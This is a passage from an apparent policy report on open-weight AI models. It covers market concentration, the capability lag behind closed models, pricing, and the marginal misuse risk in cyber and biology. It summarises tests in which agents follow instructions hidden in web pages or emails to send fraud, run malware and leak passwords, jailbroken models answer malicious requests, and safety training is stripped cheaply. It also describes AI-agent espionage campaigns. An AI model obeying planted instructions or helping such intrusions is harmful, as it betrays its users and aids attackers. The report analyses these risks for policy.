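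This is good evidence that open-weight models distribute power, and it still holds when the original developer gets the credit for adapted models. But image generation drove much of the change. An add-on that makes pictures look like woodcuts costs little to train, and its success is weak evidence that amateurs can influence the large language models that governments and companies compete over.

In 2025 concentration began to rise again by both measures. The table shows Longpre and colleagues' figures for the share of downloads by the developer's country. Both columns include only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

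| Origin of the developer | All models, 2020–2025 | Models created August 2024–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users (no country assigned) | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

China's lead over the United States is small and applies only to models from that one year. The national figures also leave out individuals, to protect their privacy, so the comparison is between organisations. DeepSeek and Qwen, both counted in China's share, together had 14 percent of all recent downloads.

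The most downloaded account of the year, with 16.4 percent of downloads, belongs to a community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer. The community repackages other people's models into smaller files and has trained no major model of its own. It and two similar groups account for over a fifth of recent downloads. These groups let people with ordinary computers use models they otherwise could not load, and their choice of which models to convert affects what those people try.

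For language models alone, the shift to China is much larger. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models and counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. Qwen had 942 million and Meta's Llama 476 million. Those two families alone give an HHI of about 0.27 under the formula above, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Qwen was the base for 69 percent of new adapted models in February 2026.

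Alibaba cannot use this position as a monopolist would, because it can't charge people for files they already have. It does gain influence over defaults, such as which languages a model works well in, which software supports it and how it handles contested subjects. The position may not last. After ChatGPT appeared, the lead passed from France's Mistral to Meta's Llama and then to Qwen, all within about three years. Llama's share of new adaptations fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent eighteen months later. Users who can leave a leader that quickly don't depend on it much, but their freedom to switch has clearly hurt European developers, whose share of new adaptations fell from 58 percent to 4 percent.

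### What a download leaves out

Download counts don't measure whether people run a model, how often or for what. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers from its own copy, while a student who reinstalls the same model every day for a month adds thirty downloads. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies store copies of popular models, so the Hugging Face count excludes their customers' use, and that some developers distribute through ModelScope, the Chinese alternative. They still find that other measures of use follow the same trends.

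The typical downloaded model is still small enough to run on a phone, though a minority of users have moved to very large ones. Longpre and colleagues find that the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. In February 2026, six small Qwen models, none above 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

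Scientists' use of open-weight models is easier to see because they have to name their tools. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined the models used in research papers. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, 22 percent used Qwen. That was half of all the open-weight choices, so roughly 44 percent of these papers used an open-weight model. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7 percent. Researchers have gained tools they can keep and examine, but they have also come to rely heavily on one company, Alibaba, the Hangzhou firm that develops Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* cautions against reading the shift to open-weight models as a general movement towards open science.

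Users have gained less in transparency. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79 percent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 percent in 2025.

### How far behind the open models are

A free open-weight model is worth less if a much better closed one is for sale. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

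Epoch measures the lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. For each day in the period, it finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the final figure is the average over all days.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random redraw of the test results, to see how much the scores depend on which tests are included. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the redraws. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model five months older, scored 153.5. K2.6 had the lower score, but it may count as level because the uncertainty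 around both scores is several points wide. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grows from four months to six.

The gap in points also suggests that open models are more than four months behind. It averaged 8 points, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that developers cannot practise for, and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the difference, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly.

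*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June 2026 analysis by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), gets a similar answer to Epoch's with a simpler method. For each open model, it finds the first closed model to reach the same score on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then had 60.

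The lag varies with the task and the user's hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its studies, puts it at six to seven months for cyber ability and about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A firm that rents a large open model may therefore be four to six months behind, and a person who runs one at home up to a year. Either delay matters little for most office work. The rise in the average lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind, since one average covers nearly three years and the other only five months.

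### Open models' share of use

Staff of the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, which covers both open and closed models. Their paper, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), found that open-weight models had reached about a third of that traffic by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13 percent of traffic and other open models 13.7 percent. The researchers described the spread among open models as healthy, since none kept more than about a quarter of open traffic.

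Chinese models then took the lead around March 19, 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. They led almost every day after that and reached nearly two thirds of use in July. Journal du Net calculates that free versions made up only about 10 percent of the traffic, so most of the use was paid. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had a 0.6 percent share over the year.

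The newest figures suggest that usage is now much less evenly spread among developers than Aubakirova and colleagues found in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, and six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of them. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 80 trillion, or 38 percent of the total. The ranking groups models by country, not openness, so it gives only a rough idea of the share held by open-weight models.

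OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its users want to switch between models and have more reason than most to look for bargains. Its data leave out ChatGPT and other consumer products, business contracts with cloud companies, and everything people run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it for such reasons. They cite a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models have 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue.

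If those shares are right, open models earned about a fifth as much as closed models for the same amount of use. Customers probably kept much of the difference.

### Are open models cheap because they are open?

In two pricing studies, one by Nagle and Yue, open-weight models were priced 70 to 90 percent below closed models of equal ability. List prices can differ even more. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, a Ukrainian report from early 2026, lists the open model MiniMax M2.5 at $0.30 per million tokens sent and $1.10 per million returned, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, sending a million tokens and receiving 100,000 would cost $0.41 with MiniMax and $7.50 with Claude.

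Openness accounts for only part of the price difference between open and closed models. Competition among hosts mainly reduces the margin above the cost of running a model, while better engineering reduces the cost itself. Suppose a closed model sells for 10 dollars and costs 4 to run, while an open one sells for 2 and costs 1.50. Of the 8 dollars saved, 2.50 come from the lower running cost and 5.50 from the thinner margin. Outsiders cannot calculate the real split because closed developers publish neither the size of their models nor the cost of running them.

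The same job costs $4.50 with Kimi K3 and 41 cents with MiniMax M2.5. Both models have public weights, so openness can't explain the elevenfold difference. K3 is far larger, and its licence restricts who may sell it. Closed developers can make cheap models too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, reported in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5-mini cost on average 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

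Two of the cost-saving techniques in Kimi K3 have spread quickly among open models. Longpre and colleagues find that in 2025 the share of downloads going to models that use only part of the network for each token rose about sevenfold, and the share going to compressed models rose about fivefold. Neither technique requires publication, but publication helps others copy them, so openness probably causes some of the efficiency too.

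The cleanest way to test whether competition among hosts lowers prices is to compare what different sellers charge for the same weights. If independent hosts charge less than a model's own developer, competition among hosts explains the saving. Most hosts of K3 charged the same price as its developer, Moonshot, on the first day. Prices can also rise. An analyst quoted in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said DeepSeek significantly raised the prices of its newest flagship models in mid-August 2026.

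Open models may also hold down the price of closed ones. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, describes research on one marketplace where open models' share changed with their relative price and ability, which is what one would expect if open and closed models compete. People who have never used an open model may therefore benefit from openness too, and comparing open and closed prices would not measure that benefit.

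### What bond prices suggest

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses bond yields, the returns that investors demand for lending money, to look for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. In theory, long-term yields rise when people expect to be much richer later, because they feel less need to save now. Yields would also rise if people expected a catastrophe, because savings would be useless after one.

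An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases, nearly all of which were closed models. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, and tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Because many of these periods overlapped, he estimated the average change in yields for each day in the period using a regression that allowed several releases to affect the same date.

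Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference, 0.27 to 0.30 points, would be unlikely to arise by chance. Neither a model's quality nor, among open models, its country of origin explained the pattern, although open models are usually weaker and more often Chinese.

Investors may expect open models to spread gains across more firms, which would then borrow to build their own systems and push interest rates up. Björkegren offers this as one of several explanations, and he also considers that open releases make investors expect more growth or more danger. His result for open models alone is weak, since in several of his checks he could barely distinguish it from the general trend. The study covers only 47 events, and companies choose their release dates. Share prices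 moved too erratically to show whether the large technology firms lose from open releases. The study gives some reason to think that openness matters economically, but it can't show who benefits.

### National models built on Chinese weights

Several countries have used open weights to get models suited to their own languages without paying for a full training run. The Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek-V3 with support from a government programme, and presented it as Japan's largest model. The Tokyo company Abeja built Japanese models on Qwen. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen.

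Developers in these countries have benefited from open-weight models because most national AI research budgets could not cover training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, and no foreign company was likely to prioritize Indonesian or Thai. Start-ups also choose Chinese models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that about 80 percent of start-ups that build on open models use Chinese ones, according to ITC.ua. This is an investor's guess and covers only firms already using open models, but the figures for downloads and research papers show a similar pattern.

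How independent these users have become depends on what their new supplier can still do to them. DeepSeek cannot control the copy Rakuten already has, but it decided how to train the model's main abilities, and it will decide whether to publish the next version. A Japanese government that wants a national model for reasons of sovereignty may be uneasy about this dependence, particularly if it suspects Beijing has its own reasons for encouraging such releases.

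### Political content and security

People who use a developer's weights also get whatever the developer trained into them. Chinese rules require AI services to respect the state's political line, and DeepSeek's models either avoid subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square killings or recite the official position on them. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

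CAISI also tested AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. It measured how easily an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on their users' passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

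The security results should worry a company more than the political ones. A factory that uses a model to sort invoices will rarely ask it about Taiwan, but the invoices may come from strangers, who could hide malicious instructions in them. The political content matters a good deal for a school or a ministry that lets the public question a model. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to prevail, and DeepSeek has replaced the models CAISI tested. Still, anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

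### Inspecting, altering and keeping the weights

Defenders of open weights have a good answer to these worries, which is that users can examine a downloaded model, change what they dislike and keep the result. Examination proved useful in Rakuten's case, where outsiders could recognise DeepSeek's design from the configuration file published with the model. A closed service could have kept its origins secret.

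Examination has limits, though, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. People find political bias or weak security mostly by asking a model many questions and checking the answers. This works for problems they think to test for, but they may miss a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Retraining a model can also remove censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China, and it did answer them. But Rager, Wendler and colleagues found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that a smaller model from the same effort returned to some of the Chinese Communist Party's positions after it was compressed to save memory. Popular intermediaries on Hugging Face compress models to fit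 on home computers, so a user who downloads a compressed copy of a corrected model could unknowingly get back some of what Perplexity had removed.

All this takes skilled people, money and patience, so open weights protect some users better than others. Perplexity can retrain a large model and AI Singapore can test one in a dozen languages, while a small firm will usually use the model unchanged or trust someone else's corrections. AI Singapore's most durable asset may be the texts and tests it has gathered for its region's languages. It has already used them with American models and then a Chinese one, and can use them with another as long as someone keeps publishing base models good enough to be worth adapting.

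## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

Criminals and spies can download an open-weight model as easily as a research institute can, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards. But hackers and fraudsters operated without AI for decades, and they can misuse closed models too. So judging a release means estimating its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do anyway.

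The expected harm from one kind of attack is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage a success does. A model that saves a skilled hacker time mainly raises the number of attempts, while a model that teaches a beginner a difficult technique raises the chance of success. The best recent evidence on cyberattacks is mostly about the number of attempts, and the best evidence on biology is about the chance of success.

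### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse. The steps are based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The table follows one of their examples, sexual images made of someone without their consent.

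| Step | What the analyst works out | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | People have long used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot using simpler software made over 100,000 such images |
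| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, without the limits a closed service can enforce |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether society can adapt | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is unrealistic, but action against specially adapted models and against distributors is feasible |
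| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer rests on | Laws may not reach anonymous or encrypted channels, and old models will stay in use even if new ones are safer |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerably to this harm and that it is hard to defend against. By early 2024 there were several documented cases with real victims.

The answer at step four depends on what the open model is compared with. An open image generator adds a lot of risk compared with Photoshop, less compared with a closed generator whose filters people can get around, and almost none compared with an equally good open generator that is already out. Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts to check how well a closed release's protections work rather than assume it is safe. A series of releases can also add up to a large risk, even if each one adds little to the one before.

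When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Some, for instance, had shown that a model could produce dangerous information without testing whether a web search would also find it. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine whether a developer should release a model. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

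### How far open models trail in cyber ability

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a system, and judged the marginal risk to be low. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and attackers already had good conventional tools. They said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

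The first assumption partly depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates the lag at four to seven months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

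The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest were for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, while the eight hardest normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

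The other kind of test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. In one simulation, a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it came out. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

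These simulations had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't make the special effort to get the best out of them that a determined attacker would.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because organisations with early access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. If the lag holds, open models would reach that level between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether developers of open models can repeat those jumps.

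A later test suggests they hadn't done so by the summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, but it could not complete the hardest stages and was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't block any of this work.

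### The October 2026 attacks

Attackers already use open models, although these still lag behind the leading closed ones. At the end of October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

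The attackers connected these models to ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model use hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points. The techniques were familiar, but the agents could try many at once and switch when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that this breadth probably lets one operator attack more targets than they could by hand.

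CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had broken into nine of the organisations, fewer than one in twenty of those it attacked, though other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. AI seems mainly to have increased the number of attempts, since CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI before and the group's list of targets grew when it did.

Researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 had reported a similar pattern in August. Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups might have expanded anyway, so this does not show that AI caused the whole increase, let alone that open weights did.

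Attacks also became faster. In a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, attackers broke in by hand, then spent about a day looking around and two weeks doing nothing. Help Net Security reports that after they installed an AI agent, they needed three to four days to gain control of the administrators' accounts. Microsoft says another group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Extortion gangs have also used the program since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of this misuse, but copies are still circulating.

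### What a closed model would have allowed

Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek does not prove that publishing DeepSeek's weights made the attacks possible. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, which customers can use without the weights. If the group used that service, the relevant failing was DeepSeek's lax supervision of its customers, and a closed model with equally lax supervision would have served the attackers just as well.

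American closed models would also have been an option for at least part of the work. According to iTnews, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV describes Chinese hackers using both companies' products. A firm that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT while attacking a Western think tank, and a group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

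But the same researchers say that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and easy to customise, and has weak safeguards against hacking. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse. An attacker who used a closed model against 200 organisations would also have to go unnoticed by the provider for all 11 days.

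Price matters less than it might seem to a group backed by a state. In one of its intrusions, Vapor Panda's agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI's simulated attacks cost roughly $85 per 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates the intrusion would have cost:

14 × $85 = $1,190 with Opus 4.5, or 14 × $1.19 ≈ $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The actual cost depends on which DeepSeek model the group used and how much text it produced. An intelligence agency can easily afford $1,190 for a valuable target. A small criminal gang that breaks into few of its targets and earns little from each might not be able to, so cheap models probably increase ordinary crime more than espionage. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3 by August and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run.

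State-backed hackers also have alternatives that criminals lack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website that a model trained in secret and given only to China's military or security services might be the most dangerous of all. A government that can obtain such models doesn't need public weights. So open release probably gave Vapor Panda convenience and secrecy more than a new ability. It may help extortion gangs more, because they can't get private models from a government and have more to fear from a provider that checks its customers.

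Chinese developers seem to take the danger seriously. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg found in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. This is one of several technical protections that developers are trying, but anyone who saved the older versions can still use them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons raise a different worry, because a capable model might give a beginner skills that now take years of training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, on written tests, AI models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

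Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants produced only a harmless virus common in research. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

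The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did no better, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a benefit. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

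Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people in the AI group succeeded. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight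 than the main result.

The participants' experience helps explain why models with excellent test scores helped them so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

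The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off, which makes it a fair stand-in for a trial of open-weight models. But the participants mostly used models from mid-2025. External data cited by AISI put open models generally four to eight months behind closed ones, so open-weight models have probably overtaken the ones in the trial since. Hong and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

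### Does broad access help attackers or defenders?

The companies that signed the July 24 letter argued that defenders need capable models too. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since staff there turned to an open model after a closed one refused to help analyse the attack. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected what he took to be its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

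Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, as many of the signatories do in theirs, but he presents it as a worry that testing should settle before release, and his policy proposals follow from that. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't refute him, because he is talking about models more capable than those of mid-2025.

The dispute concerns the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. A release gives both sides the same tool, so the balance depends on what happens when both become stronger at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a simple model of software vulnerabilities. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. An attacker's effort *A* is the number of flaws the attacker expects to find, and a defender's effort *D* is the number the defender expects to find and fix. If both search independently,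 and neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is:

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The table shows what happens in a system with ten flaws when both sides increase their effort equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

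At first, better tools help the attacker, because an attacker and a defender searching a large system will mostly find different flaws. Later they help the defender, who eventually finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can cover the whole front. The letter's optimism about software could therefore prove right in the long run, even if the years before that are worse.

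Open release might bring forward the point at which AI helps defenders more than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same software flaws. Attackers and defenders who run the same downloaded model should find more of the same flaws than two people working by hand would. Defenders lose this advantage if attackers have a better model or spend much more on computing.

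#### How quickly defenders install fixes

In this model, a flaw stops being useful to an attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and everyone has to install it. Suppose defenders find all ten flaws, but only 70 percent of organisations install the fixes in time. An attacker who has also found all ten can use them all against the remaining 30 percent.

Vapor Panda's attack on a Greek government body shows how slow defenders can be to act. CrowdStrike found that the group had used keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory. Apparently nobody had changed the keys in four years. A better model could have told the staff to change them, but someone would have had to ask it and then act on the answer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that stronger defensive tools help only organisations that invest in defence. Large technology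 companies do, and their customers share some of the benefit, but those customers often also run older or custom-built software that they have to protect themselves.

A closed developer can give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos Preview to certain organisations for defensive work. This helps if they can fix their systems within the four to seven months that AISI estimates. A small hospital is unlikely to be selected, and may be slow to install fixes that others write. Open release would in principle help it more, but it may lack the staff to use the model.

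#### What defence costs

Writing a software fix costs money once, and millions of people can then copy it almost for free. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix the ones they learn about. An army has no such reason to publish where its land mines are, since outsiders can teach it little about improving them.

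Biological defence is closer to the land mine example. Learning that a virus could be made more dangerous doesn't protect anyone until somebody has developed a treatment or vaccine, tested it, manufactured it and delivered it to millions of people. A better AI model may speed up the design, but the other steps would still take far longer than a software update. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-structure model that might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, a lead of several months over open models would protect people much less in biology than in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

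Garfinkel and Dafoe's later, defensive stage also requires that defenders can eventually cover every route of attack and that full coverage defeats the attack. Software has a very large but finite number of flaws, but nobody can stockpile vaccines for every virus someone might design, so defenders may never reach that stage by preparing for one disease at a time. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as clean indoor air or checks on people who order DNA, come closer to full coverage. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case controls on the later, physical steps could reduce the risk more than controls on models.

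#### How many people would attack

The number of possible attackers matters most when one success can harm millions. If 1,000 people try to start an epidemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If a release leads 10,000 people to try, that chance rises to almost 10 percent, even though none of them has become more skilled. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

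A closed provider can turn away some people who want to misuse its model, but the developer of an open model cannot. If a model helped novices make dangerous viruses, releasing it openly could be very dangerous even if only a small share of them succeeded. Most cyberattacks, by contrast, do limited damage to one organisation, which can often recover, so a release that helps some extra attackers may still be worthwhile if it helps enough defenders.

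## Can a capable model be released with open weights more safely?

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot refuse users, monitor for abuse or correct copies that others have downloaded. Any remaining protection must be built into the weights before release or come from the developer's decision about which models to publish and when.

Refusal training, the usual safeguard, is easy to undo after release because it teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. More promising methods try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the published model.

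### Filtering the training data

If a model's training data leaves out dangerous biology, other people may find it hard to teach the model the subject later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

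The team used an existing language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. The strict version of the filter discarded all the rest. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, sent the suspicious documents to a small classifier trained to tell worrying texts from ordinary biology. In that stage, the milder filter removed about 5 percent of documents, while the strict filter removed 9 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

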